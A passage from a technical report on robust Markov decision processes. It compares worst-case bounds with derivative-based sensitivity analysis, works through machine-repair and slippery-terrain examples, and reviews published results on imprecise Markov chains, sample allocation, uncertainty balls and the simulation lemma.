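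Raising the upper limit on the worst state's probability from 0.40 to 0.41 does not change the worst-case value, because the other two states already have the lowest probabilities allowed. In the drawing, the line moves away from the region and the corner stays in place. Lowering the limit to 0.39 cuts off the corner, moves 0.01 of the probability to the middle state, and raises the value by 0.04. The slope of the worst-case value with respect to the limit is therefore 0 for increases from 0.40 and −4 for decreases.

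An extra active constraint is harmless if it always moves together with another. If a vehicle can only slip or move, "slipping has probability at most 0.85" and "moving has probability at least 0.15" describe the same limit. Both constraints are active at the worst-case distribution, but the distribution still changes smoothly as the limit changes.

### Larger changes and long runs

A derivative describes the effect of only small changes in the set. Research on imprecise Markov chains, whose transition probabilities can lie anywhere in given convex sets, has produced results about larger changes. "Sensitivity analysis" has a different meaning in that research. In *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (de Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008), it means letting the probabilities vary over those sets and finding the lowest and highest expected values, which this report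 has so far called worst-case analysis.

Computing the bounds by trying every combination of extreme distributions takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (2008), De Cooman and colleagues prove that working backwards from the last step gives the same bounds in time proportional to the number of steps. They also prove that the bounds on the current state usually settle to a limit that does not depend on the starting state. This happens if, after some fixed number of steps, every state has a positive upper probability from every starting state. The paper traces the mathematics of imprecise Markov chains to work by Hartfiel and Seneta in the early 1980s.

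One of their models makes it easy to vary the size of the set. At each step, the system follows a known Markov chain with probability 1 − c, and with probability c the adversary chooses the next state. Suppose the known chain has two states, left and right, and switches between them with probability 0.85. In the long run, it spends half its time on the left. The formula that de Cooman and colleagues derive gives the highest long-run probability of being on the left as

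0.5 + 0.5c / (1 − 0.7(1 − c)).

For c = 0.1, this is 0.635. The derivative at c = 0 is 1.67, which would predict 0.667.

The long-run bound can also jump at c = 0. Suppose the known chain switches sides at every step. If it starts on the left, it is always on the left after an even number of steps. But if c is positive, the adversary needs only one opportunity to put the system out of step, so the highest probability of being on the right after an even number n of steps is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. With c = 0.01, this is 63% after 100 steps, and it approaches 100% as n grows. The long-run bounds are 0 and 1 for any positive c, so a derivative at c = 0 cannot describe the change.

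Škulj (2016), in *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains*, gives guaranteed limits on such changes. Let D be the largest amount by which replacing one set of transition probabilities with another can change the upper expectation, after one step, of any quantity between 0 and 1. Let ρ be the largest difference that the current state can make to such an expectation. Each step adds at most D to the total change, and each later step multiplies the earlier changes by at most ρ. If ρ is less than 1, the long-run change is therefore at most

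D + Dρ + Dρ² + … = D/(1 − ρ).

When the chain always switches, ρ is 1 and this limit is infinite. In Škulj's three-state example, D is 0.05 and ρ is 0.60, so the long-run bounds move by at most 0.125. Škulj estimated the change directly from the computed probability intervals as about 0.047, though the true change may be somewhat larger.

Škulj also bounds the long-run gap between the highest and lowest probability of any event by replacing D with the one-step gap. For the chain that switches with probability 0.85, the one-step gap is 0.1 and ρ is 0.63 once the adversary's choices are included, so the bound is 0.27. The actual long-run probabilities range from 0.365 to 0.635, so the bound is exact in this example.

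### What one more sample is worth

In practice, engineers narrow an interval by collecting more samples. A Hoeffding margin is proportional to 1/√N, so with N samples and a margin m, one more sample shrinks the margin by about m/(2N). Multiplying this reduction by the derivative of the worst-case value with respect to the interval's limit gives approximately how much the sample improves the worst-case value.

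The machine's log contains 670 steps in normal operation and 67 repairs. One more recorded step in normal operation lowers the upper limit of a by 0.000035 and the worst case by about 0.15 failures per 10,000 tasks. One more recorded repair raises the lower limit of r by 0.0011 and lowers the worst case by about 1.7 failures per 10,000 tasks. The derivative with respect to the upper limit of a is larger, but an additional repair lowers the worst case more than ten times as much as an additional step in normal operation.

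#### The vehicle on five types of terrain

Badings and colleagues use the vehicle on slippery terrain to show the same reversal. The vehicle follows a fixed route across a grid to collect a package and deliver it to a warehouse. The trip takes 25.51 steps on average with the estimated slip probabilities and 21.62 with the true ones. The analyst wants to know which terrain to sample next.

| Terrain | True slip probability | Estimate | Samples | Derivative of nominal time by slip probability | Derivative of worst-case time by sample size |
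|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

One more sample on terrain 1 shortens the worst-case trip by 2.74 steps, whereas one more on terrain 4, the terrain we would choose using ordinary derivatives, shortens it by only 0.07 steps.

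We can check the figure for terrain 1 by hand. With 12 samples, a 90% Hoeffding interval has a margin of 0.353, so the slip probability may be as high as 0.853. The vehicle then needs an average of 1/(1 − 0.853), or 6.8, attempts to leave each cell. At this slip probability, the expected number of attempts rises at a rate of 6.8², or about 46, per unit of slip probability, compared with 4 at the estimate of 0.50. The route crosses four such cells, and one more sample lowers the upper limit by 0.0147, which gives 4 × 46.5 × 0.0147 = 2.74. Terrain 1 therefore ranks first because its interval shrinks quickly and its worst case lies on a much steeper part of the curve.

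The figures in the table are consistent with a route that crosses four cells of terrain 1, one of terrain 2, five of terrain 4 and three of terrain 5. Its worst-case travel time is about 55 steps, roughly half of them on terrain 1.

#### Batches of samples

The derivative overstates the effect of a whole batch, because each sample reduces the worst-case time by less than the one before. Twelve more samples on terrain 1 would reduce it by about 11 steps if the estimate stayed at 0.50, whereas multiplying the derivative by twelve predicts 33. Terrain 1 is still the right choice, because twelve more samples on terrain 4 would reduce the time by only 0.7 steps. After 21 more samples on terrain 1, the next sample would reduce the time more on terrain 5.

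These calculations also assume that new samples do not change the estimate. Badings and colleagues make this assumption because the outcome of a sample is unknown in advance, and they describe it as reasonable for larger samples. It can be badly wrong for a single sample. The derivative predicts that observing one more repair lowers the machine's worst case by 1.7 failures per 10,000 tasks. If that repair fails, the estimate of r drops and the worst case rises by about 17, while a success lowers the worst case by about 6. Repairs succeed 81% of the time in the log, and at that rate the average change matches the prediction. The assumption is therefore accurate on average if the current estimate is close to the truth. On terrain 1 the estimate is too high, because the true slip probability is only 0.25. New samples there would tend to lower the estimate as well as narrow the interval, so they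 would reduce the worst case faster than predicted.

### Finding the largest derivatives

An analyst who only has to choose the next parameter to sample doesn't need every derivative. For an ordinary Markov chain, Badings and colleagues attach a number zᵢ to each parameter, with zᵢ = 1 if they select the parameter and 0 if they don't. They then solve

maximise Σ start(s)w(s) subject to (I − L)w = Σ zᵢ · (∂ᵢL)V and Σ zᵢ = k.

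Here ∂ᵢL is the derivative of the transition matrix with respect to parameter i, and w is the sum of the derivatives of V with respect to the parameters whose zᵢ is 1. The program therefore selects the k parameters with the largest derivatives.

Problems in which variables must be 0 or 1 are often hard, so Badings and colleagues let each zᵢ take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a linear program. The equation determines w for every z, so the objective is Σ zᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the derivative for parameter i. The weights zᵢ sum to k and none can exceed 1, so it is optimal to give weight 1 to the k largest derivatives and 0 to the rest. The relaxation is exact because these weights are all 0 or 1.

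For the vehicle's nominal travel time and k = 2, the best choice is terrains 4 and 1, with a sum of 22.96 + 16.00 = 38.96. Moving any weight to another terrain lowers this sum. An optimal solution can have fractional weights only if derivatives are tied. With derivatives of 5, 3, 3 and 1, for example, the weights (1, ½, ½, 0) give the same sum as (1, 1, 0, 0), and the analyst can select either of the tied parameters.

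The same approach works for robust chains, with the differentiated equations for the active constraints replacing the equation for w. More samples lower the worst-case travel time, so for these chains the program finds the most negative derivatives.

#### Run times for exact chains

Badings and colleagues tested the method on larger grids, in which the vehicle moves right or down with equal probability and a slip carries it two cells down instead of one. The first table is for chains with exact transition probabilities. The times for derivatives do not include the time taken to compute the value.

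| States | Parameters | Value | All derivatives | Largest derivative | Ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 921 | 1.9 s | 20 s | 4.5 s | 2.9 s |
| 80,000 | 1,000 | 26 s | 613 s | 49 s | 58 s |
| 1,280,000 | 1,000 | 903 s | 37,078 s | 1,550 s | 1,617 s |

The 37,078 seconds are an extrapolation from ten parameters. With 10,000 parameters, the largest grid exceeded the one-hour limit.

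The times for computing all derivatives are for a method that solves one linear system per parameter. The linear program would have a smaller advantage over the previous section's method, which solves a single system for the expected visits. The linear program in effect computes these visits too, because they are the dual variables of the equation for w.

#### Run times for robust chains

| States | Parameters | Robust value | All derivatives | Largest derivative | Ten largest |
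|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 921 | 30 s | 25 s | 0.9 s | 1.1 s |
| 20,000 | 100 | 1,276 s | 16 s | 2.4 s | 2.7 s |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 340 s | 160 s | 3.5 s | 4.1 s |
| 80,000 | 100 to 10,000 | over 1 hour | – | – | – |

The paper's results for models with over a million states therefore cover only exact chains. On robust grids, the program reached the time limit at 80,000 states, before finding the robust value. Whether it finishes in time depends on the model as well as its size, since it solved robust versions of two standard test models with more than 100,000 states.

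Once the program has the robust value, finding the largest derivative takes little extra time. On the robust grid with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, this took about 1% as long as finding the value. In a robust test model with 32,403 states and 12,286 parameters, finding the value took 14 minutes, finding the largest derivative took three seconds, and computing all the derivatives took three hours. To check accuracy, Badings and colleagues also changed the selected parameter by 0.001 and solved the model again. In the grids, the resulting estimate of the largest derivative differed from the computed one by at most 0.1%.

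### Choosing where to collect data

Badings and colleagues then used the derivatives to decide which parameter to sample. They tested this on a grid with 800 states and 100 types of terrain, ten of which covered half the grid, and on a drone model with 4,179 states and 1,053 parameters. The program started with 100 samples for each parameter and a 90% Hoeffding interval around each estimate. It then repeatedly chose one parameter, drew 25 more samples for it in the grid or 250 in the drone model, and recomputed the upper bound on the value.

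They compared four ways to choose the parameter:

- take the one whose samples would lower the bound fastest, according to the derivatives;
- take the one with the widest interval, which is also the one with the fewest samples;
- choose at random, with equal probabilities;
- choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the interval's width times the expected number of visits to the states that use the parameter.

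In both models, the bound approached the true value fastest when the derivatives guided the sampling. Badings and colleagues averaged their results over ten repetitions for the grid and five for the drone.

The visits rule may explain why derivatives did better than the weighted random choice, which also accounts for visits and uncertainty. The value of a sample is proportional to the number of visits, the difference in value between the possible next states, and m/(2N). The weighted choice leaves out the difference in value, so it may take samples at a state that the drone visits often but where the next state hardly affects the value. It also leaves out the extra factor of 1/N, which makes further samples of an already well-sampled parameter much less useful.

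A rule that always allocates samples by the derivative can miss a parameter completely. Suppose a transition has an estimated probability of 0.05 after 100 samples, and the adversary uses its lower limit. The Hoeffding margin is 0.122, so the lower limit is truncated at zero. If the estimate does not change, the limit stays at zero until the parameter has about 600 samples. Until then, the derivative with respect to the sample size is also zero, so the rule assigns no value to the first of the 500 additional samples needed.

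The bounds in these experiments are useful for choosing samples, but they do not guarantee the true value with 90% confidence. Each interval has its own 10% error probability, with no correction for there being 1,053 parameters, and the program recomputes the intervals as it collects data. A final guarantee would need something like the confidence sequences of Kueffner and colleagues, with the total error probability divided among the parameters.

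#### Sampling by running the system

The experiments also assumed that the program could sample any parameter directly, which Kueffner and colleagues call the strongest setting. In their simulation setting, every run starts in the initial state and the program can only choose actions, so the vehicle has to drive to a distant type of terrain before the program can learn about it.

In the machine example, a repair record is worth over ten times as much as a record of a step in normal operation, but a running machine produces about ten such steps for every repair, so the two kinds of record contribute almost equally in total. The ranking by derivatives is useful only if the engineer can test repairs separately, for example by putting degraded machines on a test bench.

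*Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues, 2017) develops a method for deciding whether a system meets a requirement, such as completing a task with probability at least 0.5, when the analyst can study the system only by choosing actions. The method first finds the feasible set, which contains all parameter values for which the system meets the requirement. It then uses Bayesian updating to compute the probability C that the true parameters lie in this set.

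A good experiment moves C towards 0 or 1. For each policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the program predicts the average counts that a run would produce and computes the value of C that those counts would give. It collects data with the policy whose predicted C is farthest from 0.5, then repeats the calculation.

The program evaluates whole policies because the value of an observation depends on earlier observations. In one small example, one action leads to observations of two different parameters and another leads to two observations of the same parameter. Ordinary dynamic programming with fixed rewards scores the two actions equally. Polgreen and colleagues' method scores the first higher, because a second observation of the same parameter adds less. But a model with 10 states and 3 actions in each has 59,049 policies that assign one action to each state, and Polgreen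 and colleagues found that the method's scalability depends on the number of actions. They ran it on models with up to 1,000 states but reported detailed results only for one simple model.

In that model, the system met the requirement if its main parameter was between 0.369 and 0.75. The designed experiments gave more accurate values of C than a randomly chosen policy or random actions, except when the parameter was close to the edge of the feasible set. At the edge, C stays near 0.5 even with a lot of data, because about half of the remaining plausible values lie on each side.

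The two methods also differ in when more data is useful. If the failure probability must be below 10%, the machine's worst case of 5.82% already meets the requirement, and an analyst who only needs a yes or no can stop collecting data. The method of Badings and colleagues would continue to lower the bound, so it suits an engineer who wants the best possible guarantee from a fixed amount of testing.

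### When the policy can change

Badings and colleagues leave the choice of actions to future work. Their method can treat the probability that a policy takes an action as a parameter, but it does not find the best policy.

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, only ties cause difficulty, as with the nominal value. If one deterministic policy has a strictly better worst case than all others, the best robust value has the same derivative as that policy's worst-case value, where that derivative exists, and the method for Markov chains applies.

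Using the derivative to choose which data to collect can lead to collecting the wrong data, even if the derivative is correct at every step. For example, when both of the machine's repairs are available, the robust policy uses the second, so the derivative with respect to the number of recorded uses of the first repair is zero.

If the nominal values are correct, a program that follows the derivatives would study the second repair and the rate of degradation more and more precisely, and its bound would approach a failure probability of 2.39%. It would never test the first repair, which would bring the probability down to 2.17%.

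A program that explores optimistically, as in the tests by Schnitzer and colleagues, would avoid this mistake. It would try the first repair, because that repair may succeed up to 95% of the time. But optimistic exploration doesn't account for how much an observation would improve the guarantee.

Other recent work differentiates the robust value with respect to the policy to improve the policy. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this gradient may not exist. It instead finds the worst transition probabilities for the current policy, holds them fixed, and uses the ordinary gradient there. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) addresses the same problem with Wasserstein balls, where the adversary may have several equally bad choices and the active constraints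 may switch as the policy changes. Its result on directional derivatives therefore needs an extra assumption about how smoothly the robust value responds to small changes in the policy. These gradients help choose actions for a given uncertainty set. Choosing the data that would shrink the set most usefully also requires derivatives with respect to the sample sizes and a way to value actions that the current policy never takes.

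## Where worst-case and sensitivity results agree and differ

The derivatives of the nominal model give an estimate of the worst case. The estimate is accurate for small uncertainty sets, but it becomes less accurate as the set grows and can miss a loss completely.

### Small changes in several parameters

Suppose each parameter θᵢ can differ from its estimate by at most mᵢ, independently of the others. For small mᵢ,

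worst-case loss ≈ Σ |∂V/∂θᵢ| · mᵢ.

This works because the value V is almost linear in the parameters near the nominal model. A linear function has its worst value at a corner of the set, where every parameter has moved as far as it can in its harmful direction.

Su and Rosenblum (2013), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, report results for Markov chains in the same form, p ± Σ κᵢΔᵢ, where p is the nominal probability of reaching a target, Δᵢ is the size of the error in one distribution, and the "condition number" κᵢ is the effect per unit of error. One of their examples is a protocol that lets a new computer choose an unused network address. The chance that two computers end up with the same address depends on how often messages get lost, which engineers can only measure and which varies with network load and temperature.

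The estimate requires V to have a derivative at the nominal model. As before, disappearing transitions and ties between optimal policies can prevent this.

For the machine, the estimated loss is 0.236 × 0.05 + 0.106 × 0.15, or 2.78 percentage points. Adding this to the nominal 2.17% gives a worst case of 4.95%, but the true worst case is 5.82%. The table shows how the error depends on the width of the ranges.

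| Half-width for a | Half-width for r | First-order estimate | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.015 | 2.45% | 2.46% |
| 0.025 | 0.075 | 3.56% | 3.78% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.95% | 5.82% |

Halving both ranges cuts the error to about a quarter, because the largest terms the estimate leaves out are products of two changes, here mainly the interaction between a and r. In the favourable direction, the estimate gives an impossible failure probability of −0.60%, while the true best case is 0.26%.

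The error can be much larger when the value curves sharply as the transition probabilities change. For the vehicle on five types of terrain, multiplying the derivatives by the 90% margins predicts a worst-case trip of about 38 steps, but the true worst case is about 55.

An inaccurate first-order estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose the operator can choose between the two repairs. Using each repair's own derivatives, the first-order worst cases are 4.95% for the first repair and 4.00% for the second. The true worst cases are 5.82% and 4.23%, so both calculations favour the second repair.

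### The cost of an L1 ball and a Kullback–Leibler ball

For a single step, we can express the loss directly in terms of the values of the next states. An adversary with an L1 ball of radius ρ moves ρ/2 of the probability from the best next state to the worst, so the loss is

(ρ/2) × (highest value − lowest value).

The formula is exact as long as the best next state has probability at least ρ/2. In the earlier example, where the next states are worth 10, 4 and 0 and have probabilities 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, it is exact up to ρ = 0.7.

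For a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius η, the loss is approximately

√(2η × variance of the next state's value).

To see why, let d(s′) be the change in each probability and c(s′) the value of each next state. For small changes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about ½ Σ d(s′)²/p̂(s′). The changes sum to zero, so subtracting the mean value c̄ from every c(s′) does not affect the loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the loss is then at most

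√(Σ d²/p̂) × √(Σ p̂(c − c̄)²),

where the first factor is at most √(2η) and the second is the standard deviation of c. The adversary reaches this limit by changing each probability in proportion to p̂(c̄ − c).

In the example, the variance is 15.39. With η = 0.1, the formula lowers the expected value from 5.1 to 3.35, and the exact worst case is 3.38.

Lam (2013) proved this formula in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* and derived the next term, which depends on how skewed the values are. The result requires η to be small, the value to vary between outcomes, and very large values to be rare enough. A finite MDP always meets the last condition. Lam's ball swaps p and p̂ relative to the likelihood-based ball described earlier, but both have the same approximation for small changes, so they give the same first-order loss.

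The loss is proportional to the square root of η, so it has no finite derivative at η = 0, and halving η reduces it by only 29%. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, the loss is a fixed multiple of the standard error of the average value.

The shape of the ball matters most for rare disasters. Suppose an action costs 1,000 with probability 0.0001 and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 0.1. An L1 ball with ρ = 0.02 raises the worst-case expected cost to 10.1. A Kullback–Leibler ball with η = 0.0002 lies entirely inside that L1 ball, but its worst-case expected cost is only 0.36. For the Kullback–Leibler ball, the first-order formula gives 0.30, and adding Lam's next term raises this to 0.37.

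Lam's ball gives no protection against a disaster with a nominal probability of zero, because every distribution in the ball also gives it zero probability, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes. A Wasserstein ball includes distributions that put some probability on nearby states, even if the nominal model predicts one outcome with certainty. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) finds that the loss in that case is, to first order, the ball's radius times the slope of the value at that outcome.

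#### The same unknown distribution at every step

Lam's main result concerns a process that draws from the same unknown distribution at each of T steps. The adversary must choose one distribution for all the steps, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular and the exact problem is generally hard to solve. But the first-order loss is still √(2η × variance), where the variance is now that of a new quantity g instead of the next state's value. For each possible outcome x, g(x) is the sum over all steps of the expected final result given that the step produced x. A simulation can estimate the variance of g.

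Lam applied this to a queue with nominally exponential service times and asked how likely the 100th customer is to wait longer than one average service time. The table uses η = 0.005, which corresponds to an error of about 10% in the service rate.

| Servers | Nominal probability | First-order loss | Loss relative to nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.519 | 0.119 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.102 | 51% |
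| 5 | 0.084 | 0.068 | 81% |

With more servers, long waits become rarer, but the estimate of their probability depends more heavily on the assumed distribution.

Lam also proved that ordinary derivatives, rescaled to measure the effect per unit of √η, are at most √(2 × variance). This limit holds because a single parameter can change a distribution in only one way, which can't be worse than the most harmful change available to the adversary. In the three-state example, moving probability from the best state to the worst lowers the expected value by 3.82 × √(2η), and the most harmful change lowers it by 3.92 × √(2η).

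### Replacing the adversary with a penalty

The one-step formula for the L1 ball can go straight into the Bellman equation. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the robust equation becomes

V(s) = max over u of {R(s, u) + γ Σ p̂(s′)V(s′) − γ(ρ/2)[max V − min V]}.

This is the ordinary equation with a penalty, and solving it no longer requires a search for the worst distribution. In machine learning, adding a penalty to an objective is called regularisation. The equation is exact because V in the penalty is the robust value. Using the nominal value there would give the first-order estimate.

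Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) proved a general equivalence of this kind for s-rectangular sets in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. When both rewards and transition probabilities are uncertain, the penalty depends on both the policy and the value, hence "twice regularized". Many reinforcement learning programs penalise only the policy, for example to keep its choices varied. Derman and colleagues showed that this protects against uncertain rewards but does not account for uncertain transition probabilities.

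On a grid with 25 cells, ordinary evaluation of a policy took 0.008 seconds. Evaluation took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a method that solved a minimisation problem for every update.

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, objected that Derman and colleagues' uncertainty set is unrealistic because the changes in a distribution need not sum to zero, which lets the adversary reduce the total probability below 1. Suppose every state is worth 10. Switching to other transition probabilities that still sum to 1 has no effect, since any weighted average of 10s is 10. But Derman and colleagues' penalty is still positive, because it is proportional to the overall size of V. Kumar and colleagues' penalty measures how much V varies between states, so it is zero.

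Both equivalences require a small uncertainty set. Kumar and colleagues assume that no change in the set makes a probability negative. Derman and colleagues need a stricter condition to prove that their algorithm converges. With 25 states and γ = 0.9, the radius of their uncertainty ball has to be below about 0.022. It also can't exceed the smallest transition probability from the state, including the zeros for impossible transitions. The proof therefore allows no transition uncertainty on a grid where each move reaches only neighbouring cells, though the algorithm may still converge.

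### Zero derivatives and different rankings

When the derivative is zero at the nominal point, the first-order estimate can miss the loss completely. For the balloon at p = 0.5, the estimate predicts no loss over any range, but over [0.1, 0.9] the success probability can fall from 0.25 to 0.09. Lam's theorem excludes this case because g has the same value for both winds, so its variance is zero.

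The two kinds of analysis can also rank parameters differently. At the machine's worst point, the bound has a derivative of 0.430 with respect to the upper limit of a and −0.157 with respect to the lower limit of r, so a ranks higher by derivative. But r ranks higher when each range is halved around its midpoint. Halving r's range lowers the bound from 5.82% to 4.63%, while halving a's range lowers it only to 4.76%. The halving moves r's limit three times as far as a's (0.075 compared with 0.025), which outweighs r's smaller derivative.

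Multiplying each nominal derivative by the half-width of the range gives the right order here, but not always. If r's range were [0.68, 0.92], the products would be 1.28 percentage points for r and 1.18 for a, so r would still rank first. But halving a's range would lower the bound to 4.37%, while halving r's would lower it only to 4.39%. If the engineer could instead confirm one nominal value exactly, r would be the better choice, with a bound of 3.41% compared with 3.43% for a. The ranking therefore depends on how much uncertainty the engineer can remove, as well as on the model.

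### When checking the endpoints is enough

A value is monotonic in a parameter if raising the parameter either never lowers the value or never raises it, whatever the other parameters are. If the value is monotonic in every parameter and the parameters can vary independently, the worst case is at a known corner of the set, so the analyst needs to solve the model only once, however wide the ranges are.

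The machine's failure probability is monotonic in both parameters. Its derivatives are

∂f/∂a = (1 − r)/(1 − ar)² and ∂f/∂r = −a(1 − a)/(1 − ar)².

The first is never negative and the second is never positive for any probabilities a and r with ar < 1, so the worst case is exactly at a = 0.15 and r = 0.65. This reasoning also works when many states share a parameter, although finding the worst case for such models is NP-hard in general.

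Without monotonicity, checking only the corners can give the wrong answer. *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (Engelen, Pérez and Rao, 2025) gives a small chain with the value p² + r − rp. Suppose p lies in [0.1, 0.9] and r in [0.6, 0.9]. The lowest value at a corner is 0.55, but the value is 0.51 at p = 0.3 and r = 0.6. The value increases with r, so the analyst can fix r at 0.6 and search for the minimum over p alone.

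The visits rule suggests a way to prove monotonicity. If raising a parameter only moves probability to states that are at least as good for all parameter values, the overall value cannot fall.

Comparing two states in this way is as hard as checking monotonicity. To check whether state j is always at least as good as state i, we can add a new state that leads to j with probability x and to i with probability 1 − x. The new state's value is monotonically increasing in x exactly when j is never worse than i, so a program that checks monotonicity can also compare i and j.

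Engelen and colleagues recall that both problems are coETR-complete, meaning they are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. Both remain coNP-hard even if every transition has its own parameter. By contrast, finding the worst case takes only polynomial time if each transition has its own interval, so monotonicity is mainly useful for models with shared parameters.

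In practice, programs check simple conditions that guarantee monotonicity, so they may miss some monotonic models. Engelen and colleagues first merge some of the states that have equal values for all parameter choices. Merging was very fast even for large models, and it sped up the monotonicity check in many of their tests.

### Bounds based only on the size of the error

Some results bound the error in the value without using the derivatives of the particular model. The best known is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in reinforcement learning. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are known exactly, and the L1 distance between the true and estimated distributions is at most ε in every state. The value of any policy then changes by at most

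γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 495, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, attribute this to the usual proof, which adds a new error of ε/2 at every step without limit, so the total error in probability can exceed 1.

Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and estimated distributions over states overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. This gives the bound

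1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)),

which is 83 in the example. No smaller bound holds for all models. To show this, they compare a state that earns 1 forever with an estimate in which the process leaves that state with probability ε/2 at each step and never earns anything again. The simulation lemma is the first-order approximation of the new bound, so the two nearly agree for small errors. With ε = 0.001, they are 4.95 and 4.72.

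Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), consider a decision maker who computes the best policy for the estimated model and then uses it in the real system. Let k = ε/2 be the largest amount of probability that the estimate can misplace. Compared with the policy that is truly best, the decision maker loses at most

2γk / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − k))).

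This is twice Lobel and Parr's bound for known rewards, because the estimate may make the best policy look worse than it is and another policy look better. With γ = 0.9 and k = 0.05, the loss is at most 6.2 out of a possible 10, while the first-order bound is 9. Without discounting, the first-order bound for a process with T steps is kT(T + 1), which grows roughly with the square of T.

These bounds are loose for most models because they must cover the least favourable one. In the machine example, the largest error in any probability is 0.15, and a nominal run lasts about 1.2 steps. If we knew only that every step could misplace 0.15 of the probability, and that each misplacement could turn certain success into certain failure, the bound on the increase would be 1.2 × 0.15, or 18 percentage points. The actual increase is 3.6 points. The difference is mostly because the machine is usually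 in normal operation, where the error is only 0.05 and degradation does not always lead to failure.

#### Bounds for a particular chain

Chen, Feng and colleagues, in *Perturbation Analysis in Verification of Discrete-Time Markov Chains* (2014), obtain much tighter results by using the structure of the chain. They assume that the errors do not add or remove transitions. If the L1 error in each state is at most δ, the first-order change in the probability of reaching a target is

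δ × Σ ½ (largest derivative − smallest derivative),

where the sum is over all states and each state's derivatives are those with respect to its outgoing transition probabilities. With δ = 0.02, the machine's a and r can each be wrong by 0.01. The formula gives a worst-case failure probability of 2.52%, and the exact figure is 2.53%.

Chen and colleagues also consider a limit on the total error over all states. To first order, the adversary should use the whole allowance in the state with the largest difference between derivatives. For the machine, the adversary changes only a, which raises the failure probability to 2.41%.

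The exact worst case takes polynomial time to compute when each state has its own error limit, but a limit on the total error makes the problem much harder. The adversary may have to divide the total between states in irrational proportions. Deciding whether the worst case reaches a given threshold is then at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number. That problem had been open since 1976, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it was known when Chen and colleagues wrote. The first-order estimate needs only a matrix inverse, so it may be the only practical option for a large chain with a total limit.

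### What an engineer can conclude

The robust calculation lets the engineer guarantee that at most 5.82% of tasks will fail in the long run, provided that a and r lie in their ranges. It does not determine how much of the 3.6-point increase is due to each parameter, and there is more than one way to divide the increase between them.

We can split the increase exactly by multiplying each state's expected visits by the change in its transition probability and by the difference in value between the next states. With visits from the nominal model and values from the worst-case model, a accounts for 2.1 points and r for 1.5. With visits from the worst-case model and values from the nominal model, a accounts for 1.2 points and r for 2.4. The splits differ because they assign the interaction between a and r to different parameters.

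The engineer can use the derivatives and the visits rule to explain why each parameter matters, but they do not provide a bound. To get one, the engineer would also have to bound the second derivatives over the whole range, which is another worst-case problem. If the engineer extrapolated from the derivatives to the ends of the ranges and promised a failure rate of at most 4.95%, the true rate could exceed that by 87 failures per 10,000 tasks.

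## Results from medicine, engineering and AI agents

A robust policy usually gives up some performance in the nominal model for a better worst case, as the machine's operator does by switching to the second repair. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the application.

### The price of robustness

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, measured this tradeoff for a machine that wears out over several stages. At each stage, the operator either replaces the machine at a known cost or keeps running it. The running cost rises with wear, and so does the margin of error in the operator's estimate of it.

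| Policy | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest nominal cost | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 18.76 | 25.68 |

Full protection therefore raises the nominal cost by 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by 12%. To find policies between these extremes, Xu and Mannor minimise λ × nominal cost + (1 − λ) × worst-case cost. The best policy changes only at a finite number of values of λ, and a variant of the simplex method for linear programs finds all of them, so the operator can see the whole trade-off curve before choosing a policy. The operator can also randomise between policies, which makes the curve convex, so the first half of the extra nominal cost gives at least half of the reduction in worst-case cost.

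This method gives a worst-case bound for every policy on the curve but does not rank the parameters. It also requires the transition probabilities to be known exactly. If they are uncertain, the best compromise policy may need memory, even when the policies at both extremes do not.

Suppose a process can reach a decision point by two routes. The first route leads there only in the worst case, and in the nominal model it always leads to a reward of 10 instead. The second route leads there in both models. At the decision point, a safe action earns 5, and a risky one earns 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. The decision maker gives the two models equal weight. On the second route, the risky action is better because its rewards in the two models add up to 12, compared with 10 for the safe action. A decision maker who arrives by the first route knows that the nominal model is wrong,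 so only the worst case matters and the safe action is better. The best policy therefore depends on the route taken as well as the current state.

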